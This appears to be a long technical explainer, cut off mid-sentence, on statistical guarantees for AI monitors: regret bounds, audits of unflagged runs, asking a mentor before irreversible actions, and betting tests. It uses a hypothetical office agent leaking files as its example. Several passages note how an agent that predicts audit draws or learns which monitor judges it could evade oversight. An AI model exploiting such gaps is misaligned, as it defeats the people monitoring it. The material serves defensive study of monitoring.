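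Bets on actual outcomes can expose the constant monitor, depending on the bettors and the allowed win. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $C = 20$ as before, if 5% of runs are harmful, the bettor who always backs "harmful" wins $50 - 10 = 40$, and the monitor fails. If 1% are harmful, the same bettor breaks even, because the monitor is right on average. A clairvoyant bettor would then win 9.9 by backing "harmful" on the 10 harmful runs and another 9.9 by betting against it on the 990 fine runs. The total of 19.8 is below the limit of 20, so the monitor passes against every possible bettor even though it misses every harmful run.

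An allowed win of 20 is therefore too generous when harm is rare, and the company would do better to set a separate limit for each bettor. Suppose the agent emails an outside address in 50 of the 1,000 runs, and 8 of the 10 harmful runs are among them. A bettor who backs "harmful" only on those 50 wins $8 - 0.5 = 7.5$. To win more than 3, this bettor needs at least four harmful runs. If 1% were the right probability for each of the 50 runs and the runs were independent, the chance of that would be about 0.2%. A limit of 3 for this bettor would therefore fail this monitor, with little risk of failing a good one. But the test works only if someone included that bettor in the class beforehand and staff labelled those 50 runs.

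## Regret bounds, with and without a known horizon

A bettor's winnings can show that a monitor is bad, but they don't supply a better one. Suppose the company has 16 candidate monitors, four scoring models with four thresholds each, and can't tell in advance which will suit the office agent's work. It can apply all 16 to every run, act on one monitor's verdict each time, and shift its trust towards those that make the fewest errors. Online learning, the study of learners that alternate between deciding and getting feedback, gives a bound on this plan's errors, but only relative to those of the best of the 16. The bound holds for every sequence of runs, even one an adversary arranged, so the runs don't have to be independent or exchangeable.

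### Regret

Before run $t$, the learner gives each candidate $j$ a probability $x_{t,j}$ and draws the one whose verdict it will follow. After the run, staff establish the true label, and every candidate receives a loss $\ell_{t,j}$ between 0 and 1, here 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, define regret as the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best candidate:

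$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{t,j}\,\ell_{t,j} \;-\; \min_{j}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,j}.$$

If the best candidate makes 300 errors in 10,000 runs and the learner makes 380 on average, the regret is 80. Papers on the subject call the candidates "experts". The learner needs the loss of every candidate after every run, including the candidates it didn't follow, so a company that labels only flagged runs needs a different algorithm.

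An adversary can easily defeat a learner that always follows the candidate with the fewest errors so far. If whichever candidate the learner follows is wrong on each run and the other 15 are right, the learner makes 10,000 errors. Those errors are spread over 16 candidates, so the best one has made at most 625, and the regret is at least 9,375. Drawing the candidate at random prevents this, because the adversary then can't predict which one the learner will follow.

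### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm, also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights, works as follows:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. Before each run, follow candidate $j$ with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight.
3. After the run, multiply each candidate's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,j}}$, where $\eta > 0$ is the learning rate, and return to step 2.

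With $\eta = 0.047$, each error reduces a candidate's weight by about 4.6%. A candidate with 50 more errors than another has less than a tenth of the other's weight.

The proof of the bound follows the total weight $W_t$, which starts at $n$. Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best candidate, $m_t$ the learner's expected loss on run $t$, and $M$ the sum of the $m_t$. The final total is at least the best candidate's own weight, so $W_T \ge e^{-\eta L^*}$. Each run also multiplies the total by $\sum_j x_{t,j}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,j}}$, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, shows that this factor is at most $e^{-\eta m_t + \eta^2/8}$. Combining the two over all $T$ runs gives

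$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le W_T \le n\,e^{-\eta M + \eta^2 T/8},$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$R_T = M - L^* \le \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Only the learner's draw is random in this argument. The losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the proof needs no assumption about how the runs arise.

The first term is large if the learner shifts its trust too slowly, and the second is large if it overreacts to single errors. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln n/T}$, which makes the terms equal and gives

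$$R_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln n}.$$

For 16 candidates and 10,000 runs, $\eta$ is about 0.047 and each term is about 59, so, averaged over its draws, the learner makes at most 118 more errors than the best candidate. The bound can also depend on the proof used. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) first presents a simpler analysis with $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln n/T}$, which gives a bound of 235 for the same example, and leaves the tighter analysis as an exercise.

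The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on its logarithm. With 1,600 candidates instead of 16, the bound rises only from 118 to 192 excess errors. The bound per run also falls as the number of runs grows. With 16 candidates, it is 1.2 excess errors per hundred runs over 10,000 runs, but less than 0.4 per hundred over 100,000 if the company tunes the algorithm for that horizon.

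### When nobody knows the horizon

The best learning rate depends on $T$, and a company often doesn't know how long it will keep an agent in service. The usual remedy is to lower the rate as the runs accumulate. With $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln n/t}$ on run $t$, the bound becomes

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln n}{\eta_T} + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t \le \sqrt{T\ln n},$$

and it holds for every $T$ at once. In the example it allows 167 excess errors after 10,000 runs instead of 118.

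The program has to recompute each candidate's weight from its total loss, using the current learning rate. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), which studies a related learner that sees only the loss of the option it chose, warns against putting a changing rate into the multiplication step. Old runs would then count too much and recent runs too little, and the bound would fail.

The table compares the guarantees for 16 candidates. The first column of bounds is for a company that planned for 10,000 runs and kept the same rate throughout.

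| Runs so far | Rate set for 10,000 runs | Decreasing rate | Rate set for exactly this many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 17 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 53 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 118 | 167 | 118 |
| 100,000 | 648 | 527 | 372 |

The decreasing rate has the better bound for roughly the first 1,700 runs, and again if the deployment lasts more than about 5.8 times as long as planned. Between those points, the fixed rate has the better bound, even if the company's estimate of $T$ was fairly inaccurate.

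A regret bound for a known horizon also holds at earlier times, but it is no smaller there than at the end. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) proves this for any learner whose bound $B$ at time $T$ holds against every adversary. If regret could exceed $B$ earlier, an adversary could then give all candidates zero loss until $T$. The regret would stay above $B$, which contradicts the bound. For the office monitor, a limit of 118 excess errors gives no protection during the first 100 runs, because they can't produce more than 100 excess errors.

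Nobody has shown that the larger figure of 167 is necessary. Harvey, Liaw and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice*, report $\sqrt{T\ln n}$ as the best anytime bound they knew of for general $n$ (they state it as $2\sqrt{T\ln n}$ because their gains range from −1 to 1). They knew of no lower bound above the known-horizon value. No later improvement seems to have appeared. They also studied a continuous-time version in which the candidates' gains are independent random walks, which are the source of many known lower bounds on regret. An anytime algorithm matches the known-horizon rate in this version when $n$ is large. They take this as some evidence that the extra regret from an unknown horizon disappears when there are many candidates, but they have no proof for arbitrary losses.

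### The doubling trick

A more general method turns almost any known-horizon algorithm into an anytime one. The company runs the algorithm with $T = 1$, restarts it with $T = 2$, then with $T = 4$, and so on, for as long as the deployment lasts. The total regret is at most the sum of the bounds for these blocks. If each bound is proportional to the square root of the block's length, the sum is at most $2+\sqrt{2}$ (about 3.4) times the known-horizon bound, as *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* also notes.

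In the office example, 10,000 runs fill thirteen blocks and part of a fourteenth. The blocks' bounds add up to about 361, more than twice the figure for a decreasing rate. Harvey and colleagues call the restarts wasteful because each one discards everything the learner has learned about the candidates. Restarting is still useful for algorithms with no obvious way to vary the rate. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies it to a method whose regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, where it multiplies the bound by only 2.71. The earlier blocks add proportionally less to the total when regret grows faster.

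### Exact answers for two candidates

For two candidates, mathematicians know the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee, both with and without a known horizon. Thomas Cover showed in the 1960s that for a known horizon of $T$ runs, it is about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, or 40 excess errors in 10,000 runs.

A simple adversary shows why no learner can do better. On each run, it flips a coin to decide which of the two candidates will be wrong. Every learner then makes 5,000 errors on average, while the candidate that finishes ahead averages about 4,960. The difference of about 40 errors is due to chance, because the two candidates are equally good.

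*Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014) describes the optimal strategy as following each candidate with the probability that it would finish ahead if coin flips decided all the remaining runs. If one candidate trails by 20 errors with 9,000 runs left, it could easily catch up, and the learner should follow it about 42% of the time. With 400 runs left, the learner should follow it 16% of the time. A learner that doesn't know how many runs remain can't calculate these probabilities.

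Cover's method needs a table whose size grows with the square of $T$, and it works only when every loss is 0 or 1. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) replaces this method with a formula that takes constant time per run, allows any losses between 0 and 1, and guarantees regret of at most $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)} + 1.3$.

Without a known horizon, Harvey and colleagues proved that the best regret any algorithm can guarantee at every time $t$ is about $0.653\sqrt{t}$, or 65 excess errors after 10,000 runs. This is about 64% more than with a known horizon, because the adversary can end the game when the learner is doing badly. Ignoring the runs in a warm-up period doesn't help the company, since the adversary can force the same regret, relative to $\sqrt{t}$, after a warm-up of any length.

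Gravin and colleagues also consider a game that ends after each round with a known probability $\delta$. For two candidates, they find that the optimal regret is about $1/(2\sqrt{2\delta})$, or about 35 if the office deployment lasts 10,000 runs on average. This equals the average over possible lengths $T$ of $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, the optimal regret when $T is known, so a learner given only $\delta$ has the same average regret as one given $T$.

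Exact values get harder to find as candidates are added. For a known horizon of 10,000 runs, the optimal regret is about 53 for three candidates and 63 for four. Explicit solutions exist only for up to five candidates. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) covers both known and random endings and proves that with six or more candidates, no adversary can play optimally by applying one fixed pattern to the ranking of the candidates. The 16 office monitors therefore have bounds but no known exact optimum.

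All these figures are for an adversary that cannot see the learner's random draws. If the losses can depend on which candidate the learner has just drawn, the adversary can make only that candidate wrong, and regret grows in proportion to the number of runs. The guarantee would therefore be worthless against an agent that could find out which monitor was judging its current run. Harvey and colleagues found that seeing only past draws gives the adversary no extra power when the horizon is known, but that in the anytime setting, where the adversary also chooses when to stop, it can force regret of order $\sqrt{t\log\log t}$, slightly more than $\sqrt{t}$.

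### What a low regret leaves open

Even the best candidate may be bad. If the best of the 16 monitors makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 runs, a learner that makes 2,118 satisfies the bound. Adding more candidates makes the regret bound only slightly larger, but it doesn't help unless one of them is good.

Rare harm makes the problem worse. Suppose 1% of runs are harmful and the best candidate is a monitor that never raises an alarm, which makes 100 errors in 10,000 runs. The bound then permits 218 errors, enough to miss all 100 harmful runs and raise 118 false alarms. Gravin and colleagues point out that earlier work gives considerably smaller bounds when the learner knows beforehand that the best candidate will make few errors. Counting a false alarm as a hundredth of an error gives the learner more reason to catch harmful runs, but the allowed regret is still 118 units and a miss still counts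 as one, so the bound permits as many extra misses as before.

These bounds also compare the learner with one fixed candidate. If one monitor works well until a software update in June and another works well afterwards, neither may have a good record for the year. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that continually estimates the risk of a deployed AI system and adjusts its data, hardware or model in response. The paper gives a bound on dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best choice at each moment. The bound grows with the total distance the best policy moves over the horizon. It is useful for slow drift, but frequent, abrupt changes in the environment can make it too large to be informative.

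Finally, regret is a total, so it doesn't restrict when the errors happen. The 118 excess errors could be spread over ten months or all fall in the week when the agent handles the company's tax records. Banerjee and Raju prove that the regret of their learning rule grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, but acknowledge that the resulting bound on average excess risk "does not itself guarantee per-time-step safety". That average can also be as high as the best fixed policy's objective, which includes a penalty for intervening as well as the risk.

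For dangerous misses they use a separate theorem. The chance that the true risk exceeds its limit is at most the sum of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{risk too high, rating acceptable}) + P(\text{rating too high}).$$

If these two probabilities are at most 0.5% and 1%, the true risk exceeds its limit with a probability of at most 1.5%. The system can try to control the second through its interventions, but the first is the rate of dangerous misses, which someone has to measure or bound for each deployment. Low regret also doesn't show that the interventions work. Banerjee and Raju treat their effectiveness as a further assumption to test in practice, and have not yet run experiments with the system.

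### Christiano's case for online guarantees

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for using regret bounds to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, he considers claims that people could use an AI that does one thing well, such as prediction, to build an AI that does another thing well. A claim about prediction needs a precise definition of "predict well", and he compares two.

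Under a batch guarantee, a predictor given enough training examples will do almost as well as the best member of a comparison class on new examples from the same distribution. Christiano thinks it is more or less impossible to use such a guarantee rigorously in a realistic setting, since the data after deployment will normally differ from the training data. Under an online guarantee, the predictor's total performance on any sequence is close to that of the best fixed member of the class. He considers online guarantees almost as easy to achieve and far more useful, because they support conclusions about a real system without assumptions about its data.

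Regret depends on the feedback. A predictor that sees the right answer can work out how every alternative would have done, so its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. A system that learns only the result of its own action may have to try every alternative, and its regret then typically grows in proportion to their number. Monitors can fall into either group. If the run continues to its end and staff label it, the company can score all 16 candidates, but if an alarm stops the run, the company may not be able to score any of them.

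Christiano also raised a serious objection to his own proposal. Suppose a predictor is much better than any human at guessing some trivial detail. Each correct guess could offset a completely wrong answer to an important question. Its total score would still match the best human's, so it would satisfy the guarantee while failing every prediction that mattered. In the office, a learned monitor could beat the best candidate on 50 routine runs, then miss 50 data leaks, and finish with no regret.

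Christiano's remedy is to enlarge the comparison class with simple modifications of the predictor itself, such as the strategies available to a human who can consult it. If the predictor is reliable only on trivia, a human who trusted it there and used their own judgement on important questions would do much better, so the predictor would have high regret against the enlarged class. Christiano calls this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". It rules out such a predictor only if the class includes a modification that separates important questions from trivial ones, much as a betting test works only if it includes the right bettor.

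### Average guarantees and disastrous errors

Critics of the argument have focused on the case where a single error is catastrophic. A regret bound holds for every sequence, but it does not make a system immune to changes in its environment, because the learner keeps its regret low by correcting itself after errors. A deployed system can do arbitrarily badly on new kinds of input until corrective data arrive, and after a catastrophe there may be no chance to use them.

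One suggestion is to use up the allowed regret during training, so that little remains for deployment. Even defenders of online guarantees consider this infeasible. Developers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the system could make. Any regret left unused after training still allows later errors. Suppose that one of the 16 office monitors is perfect and that the learner has made no errors in its first 10,000 runs. The anytime bound then allows errors on all of the next 167 runs, but not on the 168th as well. At 1,000 runs a month, that is five days of wrong verdicts.

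Defenders accept this arithmetic but would apply the guarantee to a task where average performance is enough, such as testing whether another model is safe. If the tester is wrong 10% of the time, 10% of the tests fail, but this does not mean that the tested model causes a catastrophe on 10% of its inputs. Developers can repeat the tests, and even 168 repetitions take few resources compared with training. A guarantee about the average could therefore help establish one about the worst case. The argument also requires that some member of the comparison class can do the testing well, which defenders say needs separate support.

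Critics reply that the testers need feedback too. If conditions change after deployment, people may have to supply new labels, and they may be far too slow for systems that act much faster than humans. Defenders concede that any learning system has this problem. They hope to break the human's part into questions so simple that people's answers remain reliable in new conditions, or to remove the human altogether, but this is a research goal and they have no theorem for it.

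Whether a regret bound is enough for a runtime monitor depends on what happens after a miss. When the office monitor judges staged attempts at data theft before release, the company can tolerate some wrong verdicts because it can repeat the attempts and nobody loses data. When the same monitor is the last check before the agent emails a salary file to a stranger, the company can't recall the file after a wrong verdict. A bound on total regret gives no assurance about that one email, so the learner would need some way to ask for help before it acts.

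## Learning from few labels when some mistakes cannot be undone

The regret bounds above assume that staff establish the true label of every run, but staff usually check only the runs that the monitor flags. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes such a system, in which a language model reads finished sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers. A monitor that learns only from such reviews gets feedback on its false alarms but not on its misses.

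### The apple-tasting problem

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. Someone picks up apples one at a time and tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both errors, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good.

In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) study a game of $T$ rounds. In each round an adversary presents a case, and the learner predicts 1 or 0 and sees the true label only if it predicted 1. For the office monitor, 1 is an alarm and 0 is silence. In the simplest version, some rule in a known class gives the right label every time. If the learner saw every label, its worst-case number of errors would either stay below a fixed limit or grow in proportion to $T$. Raman and colleagues prove that in this game the best learner's expected errors stay constant, grow as $\sqrt{T}$, or grow as $T$, depending on the class.

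Suppose each run of the office agent sends one email to an outside address, and only the address determines whether the run is harmful. If only one address is safe, the monitor can start by raising an alarm on every run. When the agent first writes to the safe address, staff report a false alarm, and the monitor makes no further errors.

Now suppose that every address is safe except one. With full feedback, the monitor could raise no alarms until its first miss, which would reveal the unsafe address. If staff check only alarms, a monitor that raises none could miss a file sent to that address every week. Raising an alarm on every new address would prevent this, but it could mean an alarm in every run, because the agent may write to a new address each time. For this class, errors grow as $\sqrt{T}$.

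The two classes differ in how long a series of runs can be when each run could still be either fine or harmful, even given that all the earlier runs were fine. If only one address is safe, the series ends after one run, because the first fine run identifies that address, whereas if only one address is dangerous, the series can go on forever. When the series has a maximum length, a monitor that raises an alarm on every run that might be harmful misses no harmful runs, and its false alarms can't exceed that length. When there is no maximum, errors grow as $\sqrt{T}$ if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension and as $T$ if it doesn't.

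The table adds the earlier example in which a run is harmful if the agent contacts at least $c$ outside addresses.

| Harmful runs | Errors if staff label every run | Errors if staff check only alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Every address except one | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| At least $c$ addresses, $c$ up to 1,024 | at most 10 | at most 1,023 |
| One particular address | at most 1 | grow as $\sqrt{T}$ |
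| At least $c$ addresses, $c$ unlimited | grow as $T$ | grow as $T$ |

### Random audits of unflagged runs

Staff can restore the missing feedback by checking some of the runs on which the monitor stayed silent. Suppose that a learner with full feedback would make at most $M_+$ false alarms and $M_-$ misses. Raman and colleagues give a proof, originally due to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, that auditing each unflagged run with probability $\sqrt{M_-/T}$ limits the expected errors to

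$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

With one dangerous address and 10,000 runs, $M_+$ is 0 and $M_-$ is 1, so staff audit 1% of unflagged runs. On average, at most 99 harmful runs get through before an audit finds one, and staff audit at most 100 harmless runs. The formula counts both missed harmful runs and audits of harmless runs as errors, for a total of about 200. No method could guarantee fewer than 12 errors.

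A company will normally consider a miss much worse than a wasted audit. If a miss is 100 times as bad as an audit, the same calculation gives a best audit rate of 10% for unflagged runs. Staff then audit up to 1,000 harmless runs, but at most 9 harmful ones get through on average.

Audits can also help when the error bound without them does not grow with the number of runs. For the 1,024 cutoffs, raising an alarm on every doubtful run can cause 1,023 false alarms. Raman and colleagues' method also yields a learner that, with full feedback, would make at most 44 false alarms and one miss. With 1% audits, its bound over 10,000 runs is 244 errors. The constant bound of 1,023 is smaller only after about 240,000 runs, or 20 years at 1,000 runs a month. However, the 244 errors may include 99 misses, whereas the 1,023 are all false alarms.

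Audit results can also show which records to audit next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked an AI model's labels for LinkedIn records against careful human readings. From 350 audits, it estimated 22 misses for every false positive, so its procedure sent the next audits to unflagged records. An audit of only flagged records would have found none of the misses. After the researchers added a rule about location, the ratio fell to 2.7, and the procedure split the next audits between flagged and unflagged records. Such audits can also correct estimates that combine a few true labels with many machine labels.

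If no available rule is always right, the learner can still aim for low regret. Raman and colleagues adapt exponential weights by giving every run at least a small chance of an alarm and putting more weight on labels that the learner was unlikely to see. For the 16 office monitors and 10,000 runs, that minimum chance is 1.2% and the bound is about 500 excess errors, compared with 118 when every run is labeled.

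### Fixed audit rules and stored runs

These bounds are averages over random draws, and an agent that could predict the draws could avoid the audits. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) studies learners that use no randomness, so its bounds hold with certainty. Suppose there are 10,000 runs and one dangerous address. If staff check an address after it has appeared in 100 unflagged runs, at most 100 harmful runs get through and staff make at most 100 wasted checks.

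Lack of randomness adds more errors when the best rule itself makes $k$ errors. For classes in the $\sqrt{T}$ group, Chase and Mehalel show that errors grow roughly as $k+\sqrt{T}$ with randomness and as $\sqrt{kT}+\sqrt{T}$ without it. If $k$ is 100 and $T$ is 10,000, these expressions are 200 and 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their learners don't need $T$ or $k$ in advance.

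Staff who review stored runs can also choose the order in which they review them. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) prove that the number of errors over $n$ cases can then behave in one of four ways: stay constant, grow without limit but no faster than $\log n$, grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, or grow as $n$.

Choosing the order in which runs are checked makes a large difference for the unlimited cutoff $c$. Staff can check runs in descending order of addresses contacted. The first fine run shows that all the remaining ones are fine, so only one check is wasted. For one dangerous address, the order doesn't help, and errors still grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. A live monitor can't choose the order because it has to take runs as they arrive.

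### When one mistake is final

An audit after the run can find a data leak but can't reverse it. If a single leak could ruin the company, the agent has to ask for help before it sends an email that might cause one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this situation with a mentor, such as a member of staff, who shows the agent what they would do in the current case.

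Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent's action at step $t$ avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened before, and let $\mu_t^m$ be the same probability for the mentor's action. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities, so Plaut and colleagues define regret as

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^m - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t .$$

If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the agent with probability 96%, the regret is 0.03. Ordinary regret can be low while this kind of regret is high. For example, the earlier bound allowed 118 excess errors in 10,000 runs. If each error had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the company would have only a 31% chance ($0.99^{118}$) of surviving all 118.

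The agent never observes $\mu_t$, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply those answers to other cases, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar case adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two cases, for some constant $L$.

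Even with this assumption, help provably doesn't suffice in general. If the share of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly wouldn't survive where the mentor certainly would.

The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Asking in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million runs spread evenly over them, and 1,000 questions. The agent asks nothing in at least 90% of the sections and can only guess there, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000 runs. With $L = 1$, each wrong choice has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every run is about 1 in 77,000.

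### How a learnable mentor changes the result

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern across the sections. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. It is enough for the class to have finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension, a less demanding measure of a class's complexity, is also enough if the inputs don't concentrate too heavily on a few cases.

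Their algorithm runs exponential weights over a finite list of policies that approximates the class. It asks the mentor in two situations:

- On randomly chosen steps, to learn which policies match the mentor.
- Whenever the current input is far from every stored case in which the mentor took the action that the algorithm now proposes.

The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy. The questions about unfamiliar inputs limit the damage when it does, because local generalization makes an error near a known case cheap. For inputs with $n$ numerical features and fixed values of the other constants, the expected regret and the number of questions are at most of order

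$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T \quad\text{and}\quad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\log T .$$

The regret and the share of steps with a question therefore both go to zero as $T$ grows.

A company has to know the horizon $T$ before it starts, because the algorithm's settings depend on it. With one feature and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the agent asks at random on 32% of steps and treats an input as familiar if a suitable stored case lies within a distance of 0.01. For a million steps, it asks at random on only 10%, but the distance limit shrinks to 0.0001. Small risks add up over a longer deployment, so each departure from the mentor has to be safer.

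The word "regret" can mislead here. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in a follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, that with an optimal mentor the total risk can only rise or stay level while the agent runs. It goes to zero only across deployments planned for longer and longer horizons. The theorem is therefore a bounded-horizon result, and a company that extends a deployment beyond the planned $T$ loses the guarantee.

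The follow-up paper also suggests that a doubling trick could remove the need to know $T$. That works for ordinary regret, but it can't make the total risk go to zero, because the short early blocks would use the loosest settings, and stricter settings in later blocks can't remove the risk already added.

### Irreversible changes that aren't disasters

Avoiding catastrophe isn't enough if the agent must also do useful work. Suppose the office agent deletes an archive in March. Ordinary regret would compare its work in April with the best work possible without the archive, so the deletion would hardly affect its score. The follow-up paper instead defines regret as the difference in total reward between the mentor and the agent when they start from the same situation and then act separately, each facing the consequences of its own actions.

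No agent can keep this regret low by trial and error alone. If one of two unfamiliar actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, the agent can't tell which is which before trying one. Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm close to the earlier one can keep regret low when the agent has a mentor. They show that if the algorithm's total added risk of catastrophe is at most $R$ under every risk function that satisfies local generalization, its lost reward is at most $(T+1)R$, so the lost reward per step goes to zero as $R$ does.

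In this version, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Over 10,000 steps, this is 1,000 with one feature and about 6,600 with ten, so with ten features the agent would ask on about two thirds of the steps even without the constants. The bound on the risk of catastrophe shrinks as $T^{-1/22}$ for ten features, apart from a logarithm. Halving that factor requires a horizon about four million times as long. The paper calls the rates "only barely sublinear" when there are many features and says that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

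### Limiting errors while paying for tests

SCOUT, an algorithm for medical screening, fixes an acceptable error rate in advance and tries to stay within it with as few tests as possible. In Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, patients arrive one at a time with measurements such as temperature and blood oxygen. For each patient, a hospital either pays for a test that reveals the true condition or predicts it. The safety condition is

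$$P\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_t \ne y_t\} \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } m \le T\right) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the verdict and $y_t$ the truth. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the share of wrong verdicts so far never exceeds $\alpha$ at any point up to $T$. If $\alpha$ is 5%, this forbids any error in the first 19 rounds, whereas a regret bound allows early errors. But it is still a limit on an average. After 10,000 correct verdicts, it would allow 526 wrong ones in a row.

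SCOUT estimates how the measurements predict illness and tests the patients whose scores lie too close to the boundary between sick and healthy. It sets this uncertain zone wider than its estimates suggest, then narrows it as evidence accumulates. Baharav and colleagues compare the number of tests with that of an oracle that knows the true model and the distribution of patients, and tests a share $p^*$ of them. After a start-up period, SCOUT's expected excess is at most of order

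$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,T\log(T/\delta)}{p^*\lambda_0}},$$

where $d$ is the number of measurements and $\lambda_0$ describes how varied the tested patients are. Doubling the horizon multiplies the excess by only slightly more than 1.4. In simulations with 2 and 8 measurements, SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and approached it without exceeding it.

The start-up period can be long. SCOUT subtracts an allowance for chance from $\alpha$, and when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, this allowance exceeds $\alpha$ until about round 4,500. Until then, the version covered by the theorem tests everyone. At 1,000 runs a month, the office staff would have to check every run for about four and a half months.

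Rare harm makes this much worse. If 1% of runs are harmful, even a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet a limit of 5%. With a limit of 0.1%, the allowance alone would require staff to check nearly 20 million runs. Baharav and colleagues call separate control of false alarms and misses a simple extension but leave it to future work. Their proof also assumes that patients are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that a logistic model describes the risk correctly, and that tests are never wrong.

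### Reliable mentors, known classes and familiar inputs

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor's record. A mentor with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each run would have only a 37% chance of avoiding it across 10,000 runs. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

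People can also miss harm that is visible in a conversation. OpenAI had AI judges examine conversations in which users' mood had worsened, and in some of these the judges found misaligned behaviour that the users apparently couldn't perceive. Trained reviewers may notice more than users do, but a company would have to measure whether they do before treating their labels as correct.

The proofs also assume that an agent follows the advice it asks for. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) tested a method that teaches agents when to consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, agents using this method had 26 failures caused mainly by poor checking of their work, compared with 70 when agents consulted at random moments. But in 58% of all remaining failures, the main problem was that the agent ignored the input it received. On $\tau^2$-bench, a test of customer-service agents,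 the rate of ignored input stayed below 7%. For the office agent, the company could avoid this problem by letting the reviewer release or block the email directly.

Knowing the mentor's policy class is a harder requirement to meet. Nobody has a list of rules that is certain to include the way an experienced employee judges emails. Even with a suitable class, the list of policies can be too long to use, because the algorithm has to update a weight for every policy on it. For a VC dimension of 10 and an approximation error of 1%, the 2024 paper's bound on the length of the list is about $10^{36}$.

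The agent must also recognise unfamiliar inputs. Both papers assume that it can measure exactly how far a new case is from the stored ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unusual inputs, and building one is still an open problem. The distance must also separate safe cases from dangerous ones. An email to a supplier and one to a fraudster whose address differs by a single letter are nearly identical as text. If the measured distance between them is small, the agent can send the salary file to the fraudster without asking anyone.

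## Betting tests that stay valid whenever one looks

Staff who audit the office monitor will want to know whether its error rate is within an agreed limit, and they will probably look at the results after every audit. With ordinary significance tests, each extra look adds to the chance of a false alarm, but betting tests stay valid however often staff look. The bettor in the earlier examples staked up to a fixed amount on each run and added up the winnings. In a betting test, the bettor starts with $1, can't borrow, and reinvests the whole fortune each time. Unlike a Dutch book, these bets can lose, so a large fortune is unlikely if the hypothesis under test is true, and there is a simple bound on its probability.

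### Fair bets and wealth

A fair bet is a ticket that costs $1, never has a negative payoff, and pays $1 on average if the hypothesis is true. The bettor can buy any number of tickets, including fractions of one. Let $B_t$ be the payoff of the $t$th ticket. A bettor who puts everything into each new ticket has a wealth of

$$M_t = B_1 \times B_2 \times \dots \times B_t .$$

If each ticket costs $1 and pays $1 on average, given everything that happened before its purchase, then the expected wealth after the next bet equals the present wealth, and statisticians call the wealth $M_t$ a test martingale. If the tickets pay $1 or less on average, $M_t$ is a test supermartingale. The payoff of a single ticket of either kind is an e-value. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (Ryu and Bhatt, 2024) proves in one line that no strategy can beat fair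 odds, because the expected wealth after a round is the present wealth times the ticket's average payoff, and a bettor who knows only the past can't change that average.

### Ville's inequality

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that, for any test martingale or supermartingale,

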